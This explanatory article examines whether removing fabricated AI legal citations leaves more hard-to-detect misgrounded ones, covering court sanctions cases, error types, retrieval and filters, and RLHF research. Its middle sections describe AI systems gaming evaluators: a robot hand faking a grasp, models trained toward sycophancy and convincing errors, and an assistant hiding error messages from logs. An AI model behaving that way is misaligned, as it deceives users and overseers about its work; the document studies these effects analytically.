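# Does Removing Detectable AI Hallucinations Push Errors Toward Undetectable Ones?

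## What counts as a detectable error, and three ways the mix can shift

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, an error commonly called hallucination. In law, the best-known form is the invented court case, cited as if it were a real decision supporting an argument. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Many more such briefs followed, and AI developers and legal publishers tried to stop them. Their fixes work best on cases that do not exist, which are also the errors a reader can most easily catch. The question is whether the remaining errors are ones that reviewers rarely notice, and whether such errors become more numerous or only make up a larger share of those that remain.

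The California Court of Appeal criticized a brief in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) that contained both kinds of error. The plaintiff's lawyer had drafted it with generative AI and had not read the cases. He cited *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, supposedly a 2020 decision of a federal court in Washington State, as a precedent for sanctions. The court concluded that *Goldstine* appears to be a fabrication. He also cited *Peake v. Underwood* for the rule that a party who files a second motion to end a case, without new facts, acts frivolously and risks sanctions. *Peake* is a real 2014 decision, but it concerns sanctions only for filing a frivolous pleading and contains nothing about second motions. Searching a good legal database should expose the *Goldstine* error, because the search would return nothing. The same search would find *Peake*, a real opinion on a related subject, so someone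 has to read it to find the problem.

### Five kinds of citation error

In the American case citation "Jones v. Hamilton Cnty., 29 F.4th 647, 655 (6th Cir. 2022)", "29 F.4th 647" refers to volume 29 of the Federal Reporter's fourth series, page 647, where the decision should begin. The next number, 655, is the pinpoint, the page that should contain the support. The parentheses give the court and the year. Each part can be wrong on its own, and so can the sentence that the citation is supposed to support.

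*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) lists five kinds of error, drawn from failures in real court filings. One brief contains examples of four of them. It was among several briefs for which two Tennessee lawyers were fined $15,000 each, and Judge John Bush's opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.* (2026) analyzes the briefs in an appendix. The lawyers never answered when the court asked whether they had used AI, and the court made no finding on it, as LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes. The case is therefore good evidence of what the errors look like, but it doesn't show where they came from.

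| Kind of error | Example | What a checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | *Berg v. Knox Cnty.*, cited on when judges must step aside; the court could find no such decision | Look the citation up; if nothing comes back, search by name and in other databases |
| Mismatched name | *Jones v. Hamilton Cnty.* at 29 F.4th 647, a page inside an unrelated unfair-competition case | Look the citation up and compare the names |
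| Wrong pinpoint | Page 511 in place of page 514, a test item from Liu and colleagues | Find a copy with the official page numbers and read the cited page |
| Altered quotation | Three phrases in quotation marks credited to *Fox v. Vice*, none of them in the opinion | Search the full text for the exact words |
| Misstated holding (the rule a court actually laid down) | *Espinosa*, a bankruptcy case about failure to serve papers on a creditor, cited on unfair filing deadlines | Read enough of the opinion to know what the court decided, then compare it with the brief |

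The main dividing line runs below the second row. A database lookup can find a nonexistent case or a mismatched name, but finding the other three errors requires the opinion itself, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Even the first two errors sometimes take more than one lookup to confirm. To establish that *Berg* did not exist, the court searched Westlaw, one of the two main subscription databases, then its own archive of opinions, and then read three lower-court decisions with almost the same name. A working link is also weak evidence that a case exists. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the other main database, have both occasionally linked an invented case to the real case at the same citation.

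The kinds of error can also differ in how badly they misstate the law. In another of the *Whiting* briefs, the lawyer attributed a long quotation to a 1976 decision that does not contain it, though the decision does support his point. Elsewhere in that brief, he wrote that a court had affirmed a denial of legal fees when it had affirmed an award of them. This second error reverses the court's ruling, and a search for quoted text would not have found it.

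Two broader terms cover most of these errors. A fabricated citation is one to a case or other source that does not exist. A misgrounded citation is one to a real source that does not support the statement it accompanies. A mismatched name falls between the two, because the name and the citation may each be real but no case of that name appears at that citation. *AI on Trial*, in which Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a test of legal research products, uses "misgrounded" more narrowly, only for answers that get the law right but cite the wrong source for it. The broader sense suits court filings better because a reviewer who opens the cited case has to do the same reading whether or not the law is correct.

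The list of five is incomplete. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese legal research reports, sorts failures into existence, fidelity and applicability, and the table has no separate row for applicability. A case can exist and say exactly what the brief claims, but no longer be law. Stanford HAI describes a product that recited the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions after the Supreme Court had overruled it. Catching that error requires an additional tool that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. CourtListener, the main free database of American opinions, does not include one.

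### Who is checking, for how long, and with what access

Detectability is the chance that a given checker, with given time and access to sources, notices a given error. It depends on all of these together, and changing any one of them can make a hard-to-notice error easy to notice.

Access to legal databases matters most for checking pinpoints, the specific page numbers in citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from appellate briefs and tested whether AI agents, models that can search databases and the web over many steps, could find them. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. The official page numbers originate with commercial publishers, and for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis carry them. A subscriber can check such a pinpoint in minutes, but even a careful litigant with no lawyer and no subscription may be unable to check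 it at all, since commercial providers charge up to $100 for a query. In Canada, which has a free national database called CanLII, one ruling described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search".

Whether an error is detected also depends on how much time the checker has. Each agent had thirty steps per excerpt. The researchers reviewed the best agent's misses for three kinds of error (nonexistent cases, mismatched names and altered quotations) and found that 36.7% occurred because the agent hit that limit before verifying the citation. Those misses reflect the step limit at least as much as the subtlety of the errors. Several lawyers have also told courts that they lacked the time to check what an AI tool gave them. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected ran to 193 pages and cited more than 1,000 authorities.

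Detection also depends on whether anyone checks. In *Noland*, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The opposing side had every reason to attack them, but the California Court of Appeal noted that it had not raised the problem and had apparently learned of it only from the court's own order. Some of the errors were easy to find. The brief said that *Schimmel v. Levin* discussed the statute on repeated summary-judgment motions, but a quick word search of the opinion would have shown that it mentions neither the statute nor summary judgment. In *Whiting*, the city's lawyers did notice the problem, and a footnote in their brief led the judges to investigate, but the court still had to verify each citation before it could decide on a penalty.

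An "undetectable" citation error is nearly always one that people miss with the effort they usually spend. For a small remainder, more effort may not help, because careful readers disagree about whether a case supports a sentence. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, had three legal analysts judge ten citations from court opinions and ten from briefs. All three agreed on nine of the citations from opinions and eight of those from briefs. The samples are tiny, but they illustrate that "misgrounded", unlike "nonexistent", is not a clear-cut category.

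Detectability also distorts the public record. UNC Law Library observes that published decisions show only the instances in which someone was caught and a court reported it. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes a federal court that has asked all parties to flag citation errors, warning that they may otherwise "persist undetected". Judges also set their own threshold for which errors to count. The *Whiting* court listed over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, and called this conservative because it had left out typos, sloppy citations and anything arguable. Wrong pinpoint citations are the kind of error such a threshold would exclude.

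### Three ways of removing errors

Feedback-based training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changes the model itself. Usually, human raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and score any answer. They then adjust the original model over many practice answers so that it produces higher-scoring ones. This process doesn't measure accuracy directly, so how much of each kind of error it removes depends on what the raters catch. If they spot an invented case and mark the answer down, training makes invented cases less likely. If they miss a misused real case, the answer keeps its score, and the score may go up if the misused case makes the answer more convincing.

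Retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), changes the model's input but not the model itself. The product searches a database for documents related to the user's question and passes them to the model along with the question. The model can then take its citations from those documents instead of composing them from memory, so it has much less need to invent a case. Stanford HAI describes several ways retrieval still fails. The search may miss the right authority, since legal questions seldom have one definitive set of documents that answers them. It may return a case that resembles the question but comes from the wrong jurisdiction or period. The model may also accept a false premise in the question. In each of these failures, the citation can be to a real case. The retrieval-based products in Stanford's test still gave false or misgrounded answers to more than one query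 in six.

A citation filter works on the draft answer. Its basic component can be a lookup tool such as the one described in Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024). A developer sends up to about fifty pages of text, and the software extracts the citations, matches the good ones to opinions in CourtListener and marks the rest as invalid or ambiguous. A product can then delete a failed citation, repair it or warn the user. The database had nearly ten million citations at launch and now has about 18.1 million, according to Free Law Project's current documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. Gaps in it produce false alarms. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), a reviewer tried a checker that relies on CourtListener. It correctly flagged his made-up cases but gave the same "not found" message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. A lookup also cannot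 detect misgrounded citations, so the filter needs a model that reads the cited text. Such models catch some errors more reliably than others. The fourteen configurations that Verma tested caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case but only 37–61% of wrong pinpoints in court opinions.

### Composition, displacement and reduced checking

People who worry that these fixes leave worse errors behind may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims need different evidence.

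The composition effect is almost purely arithmetic. Removing fabricated citations from a stack of briefs makes misgrounded ones a larger share of the remaining errors, even though their number stays the same. Software testers have known a version of this for decades. Boris Beizer's 1990 textbook, quoted in testRigor's *The Pesticide Paradox*, says that every method of finding or preventing bugs leaves behind subtler ones that the method does not work on. The composition effect is enough to support Verma's remark that misrepresented cases become "more consequential, not less" as fabrications get easier to catch. On its own, the effect is no reason to regret a fix, because every remaining error was there before.

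Displacement is the claim that the system produces hard-to-notice errors in place of the ones that the fix suppressed. This could happen if training penalises invented cases but still rewards answers that carry a citation for every point. Where no supporting case exists, citing a real case on a related subject will then score better than leaving the point uncited. It could also happen if a filter replaces a failed citation with the closest real match, which removes the fabricated citation but may introduce a misgrounded one.

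A rising share of misgrounded citations cannot establish displacement, because the composition effect alone would produce it. Displacement requires the number of misgrounded citations to rise when the same system answers the same questions with the fix switched on. A rise in number between one generation of models and the next can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document, which creates more chances to get one wrong even without any substitution.

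Reduced checking is a change in the reviewers, who check less, or less well, because they meet fewer obvious errors. It can do harm even if the system's errors stay the same. When reviewers find an invented case, they have reason to doubt everything around it. Bush wrote that the court must now independently verify everything the two *Whiting* lawyers write. A brief with the same misused cases and no invented ones might never have drawn that scrutiny. It is also plausible that years of headlines about fake cases have made lawyers check more. Nobody has good figures on which is happening. The legal lexicographer Bryan Garner, in *Bryan Garner on Words*, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations, and that firms have little incentive to publicise a change in their habits.

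### Counting the errors that get through

A short formula keeps the three claims apart. For each kind of error, let *n* be the number that the system makes, *f* the share that the fix removes, and *d* the share of the remainder that reviewers catch. Then:

unnoticed errors = Σ *n* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *d*)

where Σ means adding up over all the kinds. The composition effect is what happens when *f* is high for one kind and low for another, while *n* and *d* stay put. Displacement is a rise in *n* for misgrounded citations that the fix itself brings about. Reduced checking is a fall in *d*.

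These figures are invented to show how the sum works. A set of AI-drafted briefs contains 60 fabricated and 60 misgrounded citations. Reviewers catch 95% of the fabricated ones and 40% of the misgrounded ones. A citation filter then removes 95% of the fabricated ones and none of the misgrounded ones.

| Invented figures | Fabricated | Misgrounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 60 | 60 | 120 |
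| Pass review, no filter | 3 | 36 | 39 |
| Left after the filter | 3 | 60 | 63 |
| Pass review, with filter | 0.15 | 36 | about 36 |

Without the filter, reviewers miss 39 of 120 errors, or 32.5%. With it, they miss about 36 of 63, or 57%. The share of errors missed nearly doubles, but the number missed falls by about three. The filter's benefit is this small because reviewers were already catching nearly all of the errors it removed. Reporting only the share would suggest that the filter backfired, while reporting only the total number of errors, which almost halves, would greatly overstate its benefit.

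The number of errors reviewers find changes much more, falling from 81 before the filter to about 27 after it. The system seems three times as reliable to them, although the number of errors they miss has fallen by about 7%. That gap could make them less careful.

A reduction of three errors is also easy to lose. A fabricated citation that reaches these reviewers has a 5% chance of passing and a misgrounded one has a 60% chance, so each misgrounded citation lets through as many errors on average as twelve fabricated ones. The filter removed 57 fabricated citations. If the system replaces five of them, or about one in twelve, with misgrounded citations, more errors get through than before. Even with no replacement, the reduction disappears if reviewers check less carefully and their catch rate for misgrounded citations drops from 40% to about 35%, or from 24 of the 60 to 21. The two effects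 add up, so roughly half of each would also erase the reduction.

The formula also implicitly assumes that reviewers do as well on the fabricated citations that survive the filter as they did on the full set. They may do worse, because the survivors could be the most lifelike ones, with plausible names and numbers that happen to match something in the database. If reviewers caught none of the three survivors, 39 errors would get through, as many as with no filter. The formula also treats every unnoticed error as equally harmful and leaves out false alarms, which take up time that reviewers could have spent reading opinions.

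All of these thresholds can change. The one-in-twelve figure is the miss rate for fabricated citations divided by the miss rate for misgrounded ones (5% over 60%), so it depends heavily on how well reviewers already catch errors. If they are hurried or have no database subscription, and catch only 70% of fabricated citations, 54 errors get through without the filter and about 37 with it. The system would then have to replace half of the removed citations with misgrounded ones to cancel the gain.

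## 2017 to early 2024: why training on human approval was expected to reward convincing errors

The worry about hidden errors is older than the scandals over fake cases. In 2017 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and the AI company DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgments instead of a hand-written score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a person watches two short video clips and picks the one closer to the goal, and the software learns from the choice. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make. But a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This fooled the evaluators, who were judging from video. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the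 scene, which made depth easier to judge.

An obvious failure, such as missing the object, would have earned the robot a bad rating, while a failure that looked like success earned it a good one. Displacement works the same way. Over the next seven years, researchers worked out when to expect the same thing with text.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that until then had only learned to continue text from the internet. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of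 a preferred and a rejected answer, and the reward model learns from the pairs by minimising

loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

averaged over all of them. Here *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

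In the last step OpenAI trained the language model to raise its score on some 31,000 prompts. Left alone, this can push the model into strange text that happens to score well. So the researchers subtracted a penalty:

objective = *r*(answer) − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability before this step)

This is the KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to raise its score.

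Neither formula has a term for truth. A rater who wrongly believes that a cited case supports a sentence leaves the same record in the training data as one who has read the case and knows that it does. The instructions for OpenAI's contractors covered truthfulness, but Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training and asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

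Having several raters judge the same answer is only a limited fix for this. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they were right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share the same bias, which checking for agreement would not remove. For example, ten raters without a subscription to a legal database could all approve the same misused case.

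### Goodhart's law, and two gaps it can exploit

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for the human and called its scores the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and then optimised a language model against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's own score went on rising. For the simplest method, which draws many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

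gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

where *d* measures the distance from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, and every step beyond that makes the answers worse. Training the imitations on more comparisons helped. The KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not buy a better gold score at a given distance, though this result may depend on the training settings. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly.

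The experiment isolates the gap between a reward model and the rater it imitates. Because the gold model was right by definition, the experiment could not show the effect of a rater's own mistakes. Real training has a second gap, between what the rater approves and what is true, and more comparisons don't close it. A reward model that copied its raters perfectly would also reward the errors they miss. The worry about misgrounded citations is mostly about this second gap. The adage also applies when an automatic error detector replaces the rater, a setup researchers tested in 2025 and 2026.

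### A model with no authority to cite

The figures in this example are invented. A user asks for a case that supports a legal point, and the model has none available. It can make up a case, cite a real one that doesn't support the point (a misgrounded citation), or admit that it found nothing. Raters approve 5% of the fabricated citations, 60% of the misgrounded ones and 30% of the admissions. For simplicity, the reward model's score equals the approval rate.

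The misgrounded citation has the highest score, so training favours it. How far the model moves depends on β. The known solution to the objective above multiplies each kind of answer's share by *e*^(score/β), then rescales the shares to total 100%. With β at 0.2, it multiplies misgrounded citations by about 20, admissions by 4.5 and fabrications by 1.3 before rescaling.

| Invented figures, per 100 questions | Fabricated | Misgrounded | Admission |
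|---|---|---|---|
| Raters approve | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| Answers before training | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Answers after training | 11 | 67 | 22 |

A developer who tracked only fabricated citations would see them fall by almost four-fifths, and overall approval would double, from about 24% to 47%. But total errors rise from 70 to 78, and the number that raters miss rises from about 15 to 41. Misgrounded citations rise from 20 to 67, which is displacement because a composition effect would have left them at 20.

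Admissions outscore misgrounded citations when raters catch more than 70% of the misgrounded citations, because approval of those citations then drops below the 30% approval rate for admissions. If raters catch 80%, the same calculation gives about 53 admissions, but misgrounded citations stay at about 21 because they still score better than fabrications. Developers could also tell raters to reward an honest "I found nothing". If approval of admissions then rose to 65%, admissions would outscore misgrounded citations without anyone getting better at spotting errors.

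The example leaves out the possibility of being right. If a supporting case exists, the model can find it, and raters approve sound citations 90% of the time, then the same training favours the sound citation and drives out both kinds of error. Being right is often the easiest way to win approval, because a sound citation survives whatever check a rater runs, while a misgrounded one has to look plausible to each new reader. So the pressure towards convincing errors should be greatest on questions that the model cannot answer, and weak or absent elsewhere. The overall harm then depends on how many such questions there are, which no theory of raters can determine.

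### What raters missed in 2023

The example works only if raters overlook convincing errors and mark down admissions of ignorance. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs of both. They had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and another group mark the errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. Factual errors also take more work to find than refusals, and raters agreed far less on whether an answer contained one (0.64 against 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement).

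In their second experiment, the researchers varied the tone by giving the models a hidden instruction to answer cautiously or authoritatively. To estimate how many errors there really were, they carefully checked a subset of 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

| Answers with a factual error | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
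| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in authoritative answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Crowdworkers reported over half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, about a fifth as many in answers written without an instruction on tone, and under a tenth as many in authoritative ones. These ratios only roughly indicate the share of errors the crowdworkers caught, because some of their flags may have been mistaken and the two groups judged different numbers of answers. The table also leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers. Still, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors even though they had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn to favor an authoritative tone.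 Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this in Llama 2, which was trained with human feedback and sounded more assertive than rival models at the same rated quality. They called that evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied a related failure, sycophancy, which means telling users what they already believe instead of what is true. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, took 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's public preference data and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as how truthful, polite or authoritative the answers were. They then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But the effects were small, since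 no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

They ran a harder test with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the mistaken user and kept the one a reward model scored highest, to make the false answers about as persuasive as they could. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these above the corrections 95% of the time, though the comparison was lopsided because the corrections were only about a sentence long and gave no reasons. When the corrections explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored them higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, and did so less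 reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what happens when a system acts on these scores. Choosing the best of many answers with Claude 2's reward model made sycophancy less common across all the misconceptions, but on the hardest ones, 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A perfect judge choosing from the same 4,096 candidates would have reduced that to about 25%. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's actual training, but sycophancy was already present when the feedback stage began. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, raises the worry that human feedback meant to produce reliable code might produce bugs that people can't detect, though none of the experiments tested this.

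OpenAI's own results were the best evidence for the optimistic view. On tasks such as summarising, where everything the model needs is in the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of answers from the models trained on feedback, against 41% for GPT-3. But a results table in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's 2022 announcement of the same models, gives rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% after the model had only imitated the contractors' answers, and 17% after the feedback stage. The feedback stage therefore roughly doubled the rate that imitation had reached. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the feedback stage improved the score from 0.21 to 0.41. Contractors counted the made-up information, so none of the three rates includes inventions that they failed to notice.

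### The proof of February 2024

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalised the robot-hand problem as a theorem. They studied partial observation, where the rater sees only some of what happened and fills in the rest with beliefs. In their running example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can redirect error messages to keep them out of the log. When the log contains nothing about a program, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed attempt. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. The researchers calculated the level of suspicion at which the behaviour should switch, a threshold of the same kind as the 70% above. In small simulations, the behaviour switched where they had predicted.

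For the general result, let *J* be the true average value of a model's behaviour and *J*obs the value that raters would assign from what they can see. The two differ by the raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate. Standard training maximises *J*obs. Compare the model that does best on *J*obs with an ideal model that does best on *J*, assuming that neither is also best on the other measure. The trained model looks better than the ideal one and is actually worse, so *J*obs − *J* must be larger for it. That leaves two ways to get there, and at least one must hold:

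- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate the trained model more than they would the ideal one, and it looks better to them. Hiding the error message is an example, and a misgrounded citation that raters accept would be another.
- Overjustification: raters underestimate the trained model less, but its true value is lower, because it spends effort on proving that it did well. In the software example, the assistant fills the log with detail that the rater doesn't want. In a legal memo, it might be pages of quotation for a point that nobody disputes.

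"Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater's beliefs. The proof doesn't require any intention to deceive, but it does make some strong assumptions. What the rater sees must be fully determined by what happened. The rater must choose between answers by applying the σ curve described earlier to the value they believe each one has. There must be unlimited comparisons, and training must reach the true maximum of *J*obs, which a KL penalty prevents in practice. Lang and colleagues call their model of the rater optimistic, since real people choose less consistently. The two measures would coincide if the rater knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

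For the question of displacement, the theorem's comparison with an ideal model matters more than any of these assumptions. Displacement is a claim about the same system before and after a fix. The theorem shows that a fully trained model will inflate or overjustify relative to the best possible model, but not whether it makes more hidden errors than it did before training. It also assumes that the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour, so it doesn't apply where being right is what gets approved.

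### What work of 2025 and 2026 revised

Later research supported the basic mechanism but placed less of the blame on raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on whether the starting model's answers that endorse the user's view tend to have higher learned scores than its other answers. The same logic explains the invented example, where misgrounded citations scored 0.60 against an average of about 0.24, so their share rose sharply. When raters caught 80% of them, they scored 0.20 against an average of about 0.16, and their share barely changed.

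Whether real preference data lean that way is less clear than it seemed in 2023. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences, including the Anthropic data Sharma's team used. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Later work suggests that models acquire most of their sycophancy before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three model families whose developers publish every intermediate version. Across nine comparisons, the level just before preference training was at least 92% of the level just after it, and at least 85% of the finished model's. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by 4.2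 percentage points on average. On the test closest to factual error, where a user disputes a correct answer, models in two of the three families gave in less often after preference training than before it.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 versions of models from five lineages. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from models trained only to continue text, but present in every version trained further. This conflicts with Yang's results, in which such raw models gave in more often than versions trained to imitate good answers. Raw models are hard to test in conversation, and Yang's team filtered out many incoherent replies, which may account for some of the difference. Neither study's results point to preference training as the main source of the behavior.

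Training a model to imitate example answers can also teach it to make errors. Lin, Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that the usual two-stage training process often led models to state more false facts, and that training a model on knowledge unfamiliar to it can encourage hallucination. For example, a model trained to imitate legal answers that cite cases it doesn't know could plausibly learn to cite a case for every point, whether or not it has one. If so, improving only the raters would leave much of the problem in place.

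Sycophancy is an imperfect stand-in for misgrounded citations, because a sycophantic answer agrees with what users already believe, while a misgrounded citation can mislead a reader who had no opinion beforehand. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. The invented example depends on the share of errors that a person fails to catch. To measure that share, researchers need to have people judge a model's answers before and after feedback-based training, as Wen and colleagues did in an experiment published later in 2024.

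## 2023 and 2024: legal products remove fabricated cases and misused real ones remain

While researchers were studying which behavior gets rewarded when models are trained on human approval, legal publishers were trying to eliminate invented cases, mostly with retrieval and citation filters. LexisNexis said it had also tuned its models on hundreds of thousands of answers rated by its own legal experts. In 2024 a Stanford-led team tested whether the products performed as the companies had promised.

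### What the publishers promised after *Mata v. Avianca*

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline, neither the airline's lawyers nor, later, the judge could find the cases that ChatGPT had invented. Dahn (2024) points out in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that the lawyer who used ChatGPT had not read any of the cases he cited. Mike Dahn heads product management for Westlaw at its owner, Thomson Reuters.

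LexisNexis launched its research assistant, Lexis+ AI, in October 2023, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Writing for the company in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen strengthened this to "100% hallucination-free", but added that "our promise is not perfection". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which collected these statements, quotes Casetext, a company that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, as saying that its assistant "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate.'" In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, a Westlaw director said of hallucinations, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Dahn told a podcast in early 2024 that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

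The LexisNexis promise depends heavily on the word "linked", since a link shows only that the cited document exists. In that narrow sense the claim was probably close to true, although one user reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still meet this standard. Thomson Reuters had no settled definition of hallucination. One of its executives seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false.

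LexisNexis later toned down its wording. A revised copy of Wellen's post, still dated 3 May 2024, is now titled *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* and promises citations that are "verified and reliable" (Wellen, 2024). By August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was telling users to vet every linked citation thoroughly before putting it in a court filing.

### From question to cited answer

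When a lawyer types in a question about a legal doctrine, the product first searches its database. Lexis+ AI matches both the words of the question and its meaning. To match meaning, software turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose lists are close to the question's. According to Wellen, Lexis+ AI then ranks some documents higher, including recent ones, those from important courts, and those with good signals in Shepard's, the LexisNexis service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision (a citator).

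The model is now less likely to invent a case, but the closest documents in the database may not answer the question. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. A question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule returned a case about deadlines in tax court. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure order by a different judge, probably because the order uses the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name is William Luther.

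The model then writes an answer from the retrieved text. This should prevent slips of memory, such as giving the wrong year for a decision. But opinions also contain much that the court did not decide, including the parties' arguments, the lower court's reasoning, and dicta (remarks that the ruling did not depend on). Magesh and colleagues thought that language models could not yet tell dicta from holdings, which is one reason they did not let a model grade the answers. In one answer, Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the game Second Life. The opinion contains almost those words, but the court was describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. A hurried checker who searched the opinion would find the passage and might well take it as confirmation.

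The last of Wellen's five checkpoints is a citation filter, which catches fabricated citations by confirming that the cited cases are real. According to *No Surprises* (Wellen, 2025), the product flags any citation it cannot link so that the lawyer can check it by hand. If there is a link, the lawyer can open the case with one click. But none of the five checkpoints, as she describes them, compares the sentence in the answer with what the case says. The description LexisNexis (2025) gave in August of that year doesn't include this comparison either. *Luther v. Locke* would therefore pass the checks in both descriptions. The automatic checkers that Verma and others tested in 2026 do make this comparison.

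A citator check should catch overruled cases, but it covers only the case cited, not the rule the answer states. Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision on searching cars without a warrant, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.*, but a citator would not flag the citation because *Lopez* itself is valid. Similarly, the answer that gave the outdated abortion test Stanford HAI describes linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a valid case with a positive Shepard's symbol, but took from it a description of the older, overruled decision.

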